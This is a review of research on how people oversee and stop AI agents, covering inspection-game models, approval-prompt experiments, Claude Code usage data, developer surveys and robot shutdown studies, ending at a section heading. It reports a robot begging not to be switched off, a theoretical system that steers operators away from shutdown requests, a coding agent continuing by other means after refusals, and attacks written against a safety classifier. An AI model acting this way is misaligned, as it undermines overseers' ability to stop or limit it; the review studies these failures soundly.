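*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2018) develops a test that does not require a particular error distribution. It compares several games that differ only in their payoffs and assumes that a player's errors follow the same distribution in all of them. With two options, a player must choose an option at least as often in a game where its average advantage is larger. With more options, the test becomes a set of inequalities over sequences of games.

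They applied the test to laboratory games of matching pennies with unequal payoffs, which resemble the inspection game because one player wants to match and the other does not. When they pooled everyone's choices, the data clearly violated the theory. When they tested each participant separately, more than half showed no significant violation. They concluded that people differ substantially. But a test on one person's choices uses much less data, so some participants may have passed only because they played too few rounds for the test to detect a violation.

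The Leipzig averages are similarly mixed. Within each experiment, citizens stole less when theft was less profitable, and inspectors checked less when checking was less profitable. But under the heavy penalty, citizens stole more in experiment 2 than in experiment 1, even though inspections were more common and a theft therefore lost about 7 points on average rather than about 4. The citizens in experiment 2 were different people, and they faced the heavy penalty at the start of the session rather than after 15 rounds of the light one. The results may reflect habit or a slow start, which the equilibrium predictions do not account for.

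### When the opponent is a machine

Citizens and inspectors in Leipzig played against other people, whereas Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had 67 people play 150 rounds of an inspection game against an algorithm. Participants played employees, who could work or shirk, and the algorithm played an employer, who could inspect them. The algorithm was designed to anticipate how employees would respond to its choices. The researchers told participants they were playing against a real person, so even this experiment does not show how people behave when they know they face a machine.

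If the employees had played a mixed equilibrium, they would have chosen each action with the same probability in every round. A model in which they tracked the employer's choices and considered how their own choices would influence the employer fitted the data better than the equilibrium model. The difference was a little more than twice the standard error, so the evidence is reasonable but not overwhelming.

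Sohail and colleagues also gave the employee's role to several language models from 2025. GPT-5 earned about as much as the humans. GPT-4.1 earned much less, an average of 18.5 points per round. When the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before each move, its average rose to 27.8, close to the human level.

The stronger models adapted to the inspector without any retraining, using the history of earlier rounds in their prompts. This is evidence against the claim that a system stops adapting once its training ends. An AI agent that can see a record of which actions its operator checked might adapt in the same way. However, the experiment did not test a human inspector against a language model, which is the combination that human oversight involves.

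### A correlated version for humans and AI systems

*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, October 2026) proposes an equilibrium concept for games that mix people and AI systems. An ordinary QRE assumes that the players randomise independently, but their choices may be linked, for example if a system breaks more rules late in a long session, when its operator also checks less.

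The proposal builds on *correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by disobeying. The proposal relaxes this condition by allowing a small gain from disobedience, called slack, which can differ for each player and each action. Many distributions usually meet the relaxed condition, so the prediction is the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one closest to choosing all combinations equally often. This prediction is unique for any given amounts of slack.

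With no slack, the inspection game's only correlated equilibrium is its mixed Nash equilibrium, with 20% violations and 25% inspections at a penalty of 4. With enough slack, all four combinations of actions become equally likely. Between these extremes, the theory can represent correlations between the players' choices that an ordinary QRE cannot.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two concepts on twelve games with two options per player. They used existing data on human play and collected 201,600 decisions from six OpenAI models. The table shows the average divergence between the predicted and observed distributions, where zero is a perfect fit.

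| Players | Correlated QRE | Ordinary logistic QRE |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 0.0040 | 0.0093 |
| AI and AI | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| Human and AI | 0.100 | 0.089 |

The correlated version fits human play much better, but the comparison favours it. In a game with two options per player, it has four adjustable slack values to fit a distribution with only three independent numbers, while the ordinary version has a single sensitivity. Both were also judged on the data used to fit them. In a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues allowed the correlated version only one slack value for all players and actions. Its divergence for human play was then 0.0072, a more modest improvement but still about a fifth lower than the ordinary QRE's. Both concepts fit the AI models' play far worse than they fit human play.

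The correlated version did better in most of the larger games that only AI models played, and in all 56 comparisons from a three-player game. It did poorly when the models almost always played the same combination of actions, because the entropy rule favours more evenly spread probabilities.

The ordinary QRE fits better for humans against AI systems, the case that motivated the proposal. But no person and AI system played each other. Zhao and colleagues constructed these data by multiplying the frequencies of human choices by those of AI choices, which makes the two sides' choices independent. Correlation, the proposed theory's main addition, could not improve the fit to such data, so the result is no evidence of how correlated the choices of a real operator and a real AI system would be.

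## Controlled experiments on stopping and approving machines

The inspectors in Leipzig only had to decide whether to check someone, and roughly half of the people they could check were thieves. An operator at an approval prompt is usually busy with other work and rarely sees a harmful request. In experiments closer to the operator's situation, researchers hide a harmful action or faulty result among ordinary ones and record whether people stop it.

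People who let a harmful action through may not have looked at it, may have read it without understanding what it would do, or may have trusted the machine to be right. Some realise they could stop the machine but are reluctant to. Most of these experiments record only the final decision, so readers have to infer the cause from how each was designed.

### One dangerous command

In the largest of these experiments, run by Anthropic, 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command planted in their session. The company described the experiment in the August 2026 post that announced automatic review as Claude Code's default. Approving the command did no damage because the researchers had changed only the text of the prompt. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation measured their answers to the prompts.

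With so many testers, chance would move the catch rate by only about two percentage points either way. It is much less clear how well the rate applies to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than real users, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and do not track anyone's attention over time. People may stop reading as a session goes on, but the decline could also have another source. The researchers do not explain in the post how they chose when to make the swap. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of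 the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

The decline counts against misunderstanding as the main cause, because testers presumably understood commands as well after 50 prompts as before. Inattention could explain it, but so could growing trust in an agent that had so far requested nothing dangerous. Some testers may have understood the command and approved it because they had nothing to lose in a test environment. Measuring reading times or questioning testers after the session would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

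### The testers and the classifier

Anthropic also ran its automated classifier on the same commands, and it blocked 937, or 89%. The post gives how many commands the testers and the classifier disagreed on, and the rest of this table follows from the totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's decisions, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of 6. Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve a command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%. This probably understates what a human could add, since someone who saw only the commands that had passed a classifier might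 face fewer prompts or treat them differently.

The comparison also favours the classifier in some ways. Anthropic designed it to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and a "clearly dangerous" command is likely to be one of these. Apollo Research, an outside AI testing company, wrote harder attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

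The post does not give a false-stop rate for either side, so the classifier's 89% may partly reflect blocking too much. This doubt does not apply to the testers' low catch rate, because very few of them can have been refusing everything.

The post is a product announcement and omits many details that a research paper would include, such as the wording of the dangerous commands and the testers' experience with code. It calls them professional testers, but a caption on one of its charts calls them paid developers. The difference matters because a tester who cannot read shell commands, the typed instructions that such an agent runs, could have missed the danger because they did not understand the command.

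Simon Willison (2026), a programmer commenting on the results on his weblog, readily accepted that constantly asking people for confirmation does not keep them safe. But he pointed out that the classifier meant to replace the human operator would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands run. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

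### When supervision is the whole job

Yan's experiment with a simulated day found a much higher catch rate and also measured false stops. Its 113 participants supervised an assistant that handled email, travel and shopping. The day included 7 overreaching actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, and 11 that the user's request made necessary, such as booking a ride to the airport.

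Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model let 8 actions run and passed the other 10 to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Every action | Automated review first | Own rules |
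|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Participants who decided on every action completed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so f was 5.9%, compared with an h of 59.6%. With automated review, f was 3.1%. Those who wrote rules also had a high completion rate. People in all three groups could clearly tell necessary actions from unnecessary ones.

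The automated reviewer referred all 7 overreaching actions to the participants, so a person had approved every one that ran in that group. These participants knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request. In Tong's warehouse model, such selective requests make the operator more suspicious. Yet these participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that was prompted for every action. The difference may be due to chance, but selective prompts did not make people noticeably more suspicious.

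Rules protected people least, mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to them. Those rules prompted them about 199 overreaching actions, and they approved 133. "Allow" rules let another 15 run, and "never" rules blocked 31. People with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action themselves. Once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules, the time they saved was small enough to be due to chance.

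Even if we count all 31 automatic blocks as refusals, 60% of the overreaching actions ran, compared with 40% in the group without rules. People who chose "never" removed actions they disliked from the prompts, which raised the approval rate for the rest, but this does not fully explain the gap. The experiment does not show why more actions ran. Writing a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

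An action outside the request is also not necessarily harmful. When participants were prompted for every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action raises h from about 60% to 68%. Approval was lowest, at 21%, for a public post about the trip, and about a third approved each of the other five actions.

Every prompt described its action in plain language, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain most of these approvals. The approvals reflect a mixture of inattention, trust in the assistant and real agreement with what it proposed. Some people also changed their minds. Participants approved 24 of the 56 overreaching actions that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take and that later reached them as prompts.

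The study had only one author and put no real money or data at risk, but Yan had registered the analysis in advance. Late in recruitment, all new participants went into the group with rules, which weakens the random assignment. The result was similar among the 94 participants who joined before that change.

### Approving a plan

A plan settles more of the decision before the agent starts than a rule that requires the agent to ask. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that operate websites on a user's behalf, with 48 participants in a live web environment. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies built around a plan, but these strategies did not improve people's success in correcting problematic actions to the same extent once those actions became visible.

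A better procedure can therefore reduce the number of harmful actions without raising the share that operators catch. In the notation of the first section, it lowers p and leaves h largely unchanged. Interviews suggested that participants intervened when they could recognise that a moment needed their judgement, and that having a stop control was not enough.

### Rare targets

Yan's and Anthropic's experiments differ in almost every respect, so no single difference can explain the gap between their catch rates. But two of the differences, how rare the harmful actions were and whether people had other work to do, correspond to effects that psychologists had already measured.

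More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were overreaching, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among possibly dozens of ordinary ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

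The searchers knew what they were looking for and had no reason to trust anyone else's judgement, so neither misunderstanding nor misplaced trust explains the misses. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues showed that people demanded stronger evidence before reporting a target, though their ability to distinguish targets did not decline. In the terms used here, h and f fall together, so an operator who sees few harmful requests should catch a smaller share of them but also make fewer false stops.

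Several attempts to correct this failed, but a short burst of practice with common targets and immediate feedback helped. People then kept to a better standard for a while after targets became rare again. The planted errors that Yin and colleagues propose as a basis for pay could also provide this practice, provided that operators learn promptly which ones they missed.

Rarity alone cannot explain Anthropic's result, since the searchers still found 70% of the rare tools. But the searchers only had to check the pictures, while the testers also had code to write.

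### Monitoring a reliable machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) used a flight simulator to study how other work affects people's monitoring of automation. Participants steered the aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine instruments for malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch. For some participants, the system's reliability stayed constant at either a high or a low level. For others, it alternated between the two every ten minutes.

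After about 20 minutes of monitoring automation alongside other tasks, people whose automation had constant reliability, whether high or low, caught far fewer of its failures than people whose automation kept changing in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. They evidently understood the instruments and could notice a failure. The misses came from inattention, caused by a settled expectation about the machine and by the competing tasks.

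This is close to the situation of a programmer who answers approval prompts while thinking about code. It also makes the difference between Anthropic's and Yan's results less surprising, because Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted. For a strategic operator, competing work means giving up more to make each check. The machine's past behaviour also had an effect in the flight simulator, where automation that behaved the same way for long periods discouraged people from checking it, even when it was not especially good.

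*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, concluded that both experts and novices neglect to monitor automation and that simple practice does not overcome the problem. It also concluded that automation bias affects both teams and individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. A person with this bias may overlook a problem because the machine did not report it, or may follow a wrong recommendation.

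That conclusion raises a doubt about Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which calls for human overseers to be aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy if instructions do not prevent the bias.

### Wrong advice from an AI system

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale of cancer risk. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of these ratings wrong.

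When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all three levels of experience gave the right rating in about 80% to 82% of cases. When it was wrong, the least experienced gave the right rating in about 20% of cases, the moderately experienced in about 25%, and the most experienced in about 45%.

Inattention like that seen in the flight simulator is not the most likely cause of these errors, because the doctors' task was to look at the images and rate them. The design mainly measures misplaced trust. Experience reduced the errors, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right. If the AI system were usually correct, an employer who judged the radiologists by their usual accuracy would hardly notice a difference between the groups.

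### Checking finished code

An October 2026 experiment tracked how people checked an agent's code, in enough detail to show where their checking failed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with some knowledge of the Python programming language six short tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check that pointed to the error, and in two it contained a *silent defect*, an error that the check did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

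Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they found and repaired only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In one task, the agent totalled a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the total should have been zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues coded what each participant did and traced the 43 failures to these points:

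| What happened | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in general terms | 23 |
| Tested for a risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |

Neglect can explain only a few of these failures, since participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases. Most often they did something that could not have exposed the error, such as asking the agent to check its own work. They seem to have misunderstood what a check can establish and to have trusted the passing result. Consistent with this, beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

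Participants' confidence gave almost no warning of failure. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their behaviour was more informative. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. When they caught the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, probably because they were reading and thinking, which a supervisor who measured oversight by clicks would miss.

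Halfway through the session, participants saw how their first three solutions had fared. They then resolved 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. Their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. This improvement may overstate what feedback would do at work, because some participants came to suspect that the tasks contained traps. Also, in ordinary use, nobody reports a silent defect until it causes trouble.

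A visible failure may also have made people briefly more careful. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The evidence is thin because those 11 cases came from only six people and the tasks varied in difficulty, from 8% of defects resolved in the hardest to 75% in the easiest. Still, the effect is plausible and resembles that of the changing automation in the flight simulator.

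Better displays have so far improved speed more than accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people verify the work of an agent that uses a computer. Such agents usually show a record of their reasoning and actions. A new way of presenting this record helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make their judgements more accurate. This could do harm if the added confidence leads people to stop checking earlier.

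### Robots that object

A few robot studies examine people who know they can switch a machine off but hesitate, whereas in all the experiments above, people failed to see a reason to stop the machine. In *Daisy, Daisy, give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people worked with a robot and then switched it off. They hesitated about three times as long when the robot had behaved intelligently and agreeably as when it had done neither.

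In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interacting persons from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had participants complete tasks with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The experimenter then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The researchers had programmed it to beg about half of them not to.

Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on. The other 30 switched it off, but took roughly twice as long as people who had heard no plea. Those who left it on often explained that the robot had asked them to. Others felt sorry for it or were afraid of doing something wrong. People hesitated longest when their earlier interaction with the robot had been purely functional, possibly because the plea surprised them more. The researchers had expected the plea to work best after a friendly conversation.

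This design comes closest to measuring reluctance, although participants' fear of doing something wrong partly reflects uncertainty about what the experimenter wanted. Inattention is unlikely to explain the result, because the robot had just drawn attention to the switch. But the experimenter had left the choice to the participants, and leaving the robot on harmed nobody. Someone who expected the robot to cause an accident might have ignored its plea.

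The off switch worked throughout and the robot did not block it, but the plea stopped almost a third of those who heard it from using the switch. *Human Control* describes the same possibility in theory, where a system obeys every shutdown request it receives but influences the operator so that the operator never makes some requests.

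## Usage records and surveys of people who supervise coding agents

The companies that run coding agents have records of millions of real decisions, made by people with their own work at stake. The records show how often people approve or refuse requests and how often they interrupt the agent. But nobody has marked which of those requests were harmful, whereas researchers who plant a harmful command in an experiment know which request the user should refuse. Interviews and surveys add the reasons people give for their decisions.

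### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from millions of interactions in late 2025 and early 2026. Users of Claude Code could turn on full automatic approval, which let every action run without an approval prompt. They could also interrupt the agent during a *turn*, the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

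Anthropic attributes both trends to a single change in how users supervise the agent. Users who approve each action can reject a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Users who let the agent run have to watch it and step in when needed. If this is right, experienced users are giving up approval of each action and taking on the harder task of interrupting. The records include only the interruptions that happened, so they don't show how often users should have interrupted but didn't.

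### Other explanations for the rise

The two averages do not show that the same people both use automatic approval and interrupt the agent. If 40% of experienced users' turns ran with automatic approval and nobody interrupted any of them, interruptions in 15% of the remaining turns would still give 9% overall.

People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. The figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared 152 days later, on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. To tell whether they developed this preference through use or began with it, one would have to compare their own early and late sessions.

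Anthropic acknowledges two more possibilities. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the increase may come from users finding the setting they wanted all along. Turn length could matter as well, since a longer turn offers more opportunities to interrupt.

By contrast, the company's own employees intervened less over time. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This result does not contradict the other measure, because it tracks interventions per session over calendar time, but it shows that people gaining experience with an improving agent do not necessarily intervene more.

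Human involvement also seems to decline as tasks become more complex. Anthropic examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. A language model classified the actions, and checks found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

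### Few recorded interruptions concern danger

The study also had a language model sort 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code by their apparent reason. These were the most common:

| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
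| The requirements had changed | 5% |

None of the five reasons is about danger, but they add up to 68%, so danger may be among the rarer reasons. Some of the corrections may also have prevented real damage. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions to check the labels.

Even a clumsy approach to a programming task is harmful in the sense used here, although little is at stake. In many of these interruptions, users are therefore correctly stopping a minor harm. In others, they are not judging the action at all, for example when they already have enough help. The interruption rate is a poor guide to how people would respond to a serious threat.

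### Prompts, plans and settings

The 3% refusal rate in the first section means that users approve 97% of permission prompts. They accept only 61% of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to the same August 2026 post by Anthropic.

An earlier post by Anthropic put the approval rate for prompts at 93%, so the reported refusal rate has fallen from 7% to 3%. Neither post gives the period or sample behind its figure, and the method of counting may have changed. Refusals may also have fallen because agents improved or because users became less attentive. Rules that let routine commands run without a prompt should have raised the refusal rate, because they remove easy approvals from the count.

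Anthropic interprets the difference in rejection rates between prompts and plans as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one is an ordinary way of revising it. A perfectly attentive user would reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands if those were the proportions that were unsuitable. The difference does show that users do not simply accept whatever the agent proposes.

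Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. According to the post, 5% allow any shell command. Another 43% allow whatever runs through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. It is unclear from the post whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the second case, about 24% of all active users would have such a broad rule.

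Besides these rules, 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. The 97% therefore covers only the requests that still reach a person.

### What an approval rate leaves open

Even for those requests, the approval rate does not show the catch rate h or the false-stop rate f. The four imaginary groups below all approve 97% of requests.

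| Share of requests that are harmful | Catch rate h | False-stop rate f | Harmful actions allowed per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 3% | 3% | 3% | 29 |
| 1% | 80% | 2.2% | 2 |
| 10% | 30% | 0% | 70 |

The first group makes no errors, while the second refuses requests at random. Distinguishing them requires establishing which requests were harmful, as the planted-command experiment did.

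Anthropic came closest to doing this with real work when it examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A language model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

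The people answering the prompts evidently did not prevent all serious harm, but the comparison between manual approval and automated review is weaker than it looks. Users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the work they had to do. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety system flagged harmless sessions more readily under automated review, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if the true risk were the same. Some of the harmful actions under manual approval may also have run under a user's standing rule, without anyone seeing a prompt.

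### Records from outside Anthropic

Stanford researchers built *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent collection of almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose developers had agreed to have their sessions logged. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code.

In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, about half the rate among Anthropic's experienced users. Most of the oversight in these records came after the agent had finished. A language model classified about 46% of the users' prompts as correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

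The interruption rate stayed between 3.5% and 5.2% whether the agent wrote nearly all of the code, some of it or none. If people who delegate more also interrupt more, the difference might have been clearer. This is only weak evidence against Anthropic's reading, because a user can let the agent write all the code and still approve each command.

Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, whereas Anthropic found that it asked more often than users interrupted. Different definitions may explain part of this disagreement, since Anthropic's reasons for stops include gathering test results and requesting passwords, not only asking clarifying questions.

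The sources agree about plans. In the Stanford data, presenting a finished plan made up only 0.1% of all agent actions but was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions, so users often stepped in just before the agent began to change anything.

The collection is biased. It covers early adopters who work in public, and 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. If a user discarded all of the output from a session, the session's log usually didn't reach the collection, so some of the worst failures are missing.

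*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises an analysis of 11,579 sessions with the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and instead refined their requests as they went. They managed the agent throughout, but also had it do some of the checking.

OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with any of these. Its coding agent, Codex, works inside a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. According to OpenAI's *running codex safely*, low-risk actions inside the sandbox should run freely, and the agent needs approval to act outside it. In internal traffic from March 2026, OpenAI found that an automated reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to go beyond the sandbox. The approval rate was 99.93% when actions inside the sandbox were also counted. Neither figure measures human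 approval, but the difference between them shows how much an approval rate depends on which actions trigger a request.

### What developers say about permission requests

The records do not show whether a user who approved a command had read it. *Let the Agent Do It?*, which the first section cited on how oversight varies, uses people's own accounts. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026, and a survey designed from their answers. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permission requests, and they could choose several answers.

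| How they handle requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Risk and surprise make people more careful. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. Repetition has the opposite effect, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said they had three hours to deliver some code, and that they generated it, read none of it, and shipped it once a test had worked.

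*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people may approve requests repeatedly because they are tired or facing a deadline, so a tool should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. This matters for systems that use past decisions to choose which approval requests to stop making.

A user's refusal can be equally ambiguous. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach stayed within the limit set by the refusals. Those refusals would count as successful stops in a usage record, even if the agent then did much the same thing by other means.

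### Careful with code, less careful with actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Respondents rated how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading passwords and other secrets. Of the respondents, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

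People who review an agent's code carefully are not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who thoroughly reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. An action such as sending a file to an outside server may leave no trace in the code for a later review to catch.

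Developers who knew about the risks did not report closer review either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more frequent approval without close review for six of the seven types of action. The survey took place at a single time and unmeasured habits could explain both answers, so it does not show that awareness makes people careless. But it gives little support to the hope that awareness alone will make overseers more vigilant.

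Developers differed greatly in how much independence they gave agents. Respondents rated this for 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and individuals' own patterns of giving agents more independence in some activities than in others. Even in planning, where people were most cautious, 13% let the agent work independently. An average catch rate may therefore be a poor predictor of how well the particular person answering a prompt will catch problems.

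Wu and colleagues offer four explanations only as hypotheses for later studies:

- A preview of an action's effects leads to closer review and better decisions.
- People who watch the agent and interrupt when needed review its requests less closely.
- Review becomes less careful as the number of requests in a session grows.
- Demanding supervision leads people to approve code they do not fully understand, rather than the other way round.

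The hypothesis about watching and interrupting resembles the change of method that Anthropic inferred from its records. The hypothesis about the number of requests is consistent with the planted-command experiment, in which refusals declined over a session. Neither source establishes the cause.

Two smaller studies suggest that many developers do not aim to vet everything. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. These developers planned the work with the agent, as well as setting limits, monitoring and reviewing. They settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The second study, *Hedwig* (2026), presents a system that adjusts how often an agent consults its user.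 In its survey of 21 experienced users, 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and another 2 only when something risky or unexpected happened.

### Where statements and records agree

People's stated reasons for intervening match the usage records fairly well. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

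That 34% can be consistent with danger's absence from the most common reasons in Anthropic's records, because the 34% is a share of survey respondents and the records count interruptions. A developer who stopped one dangerous command and corrected the agent a hundred times would count fully towards the 34%, but danger would account for only one of their 101 recorded interruptions.

Claims about attention are harder to check. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions. An approval rate of 97% is consistent with this, because a careful reader would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. However, people tend to overstate their own diligence, and both surveys relied on volunteers recruited largely through professional networks, social media and an online panel. Wu and colleagues also discarded 251 responses completed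 too quickly, which probably improved the data but may have removed some of the least careful respondents.

The clearest conflict is between the limits people describe and the settings they choose. In the same survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never grant it full administrative control of the machine. But a rule that lets Claude Code run any Python program can allow it to read any file the user can read, including stored passwords, without asking for approval. The survey and the settings data cover different people, so they cannot show how many people describe such a limit and also use a rule that overrides it. Some users probably still believe in a limit that their settings no longer enforce.

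## Case reports of accidents, late stops and company pauses

After an accident, investigators know what the harm was, which usage records rarely show. They can often work out who could have stopped the system, what that person knew and how late they acted. But they investigate cases because something went wrong, so even a large collection of cases can't be used to estimate how often operators catch problems in time.

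Perez had two language models label about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained for analysis. Operators could still be stopping most harmful actions, because a collection of harms leaves out actions that were blocked before they did damage. Suppose operators block 900 of every 1,000 harmful actions before any damage occurs and halt 20 of the other 100 midway. The collection would contain only those 100 and show no stop in 80% of them, although operators had stopped 92% of the 1,000.

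Perez found that, for physical harms and AI agents, the technical capacity to stop the system was mostly what was missing. But sometimes nobody stops a machine even though anyone present could. In February 2026, a man was caught at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and for more than twenty minutes riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. In the best-documented case of an operator failing to stop an AI system, the safety driver also had the means and the authority to act.

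### The test car in Tempe

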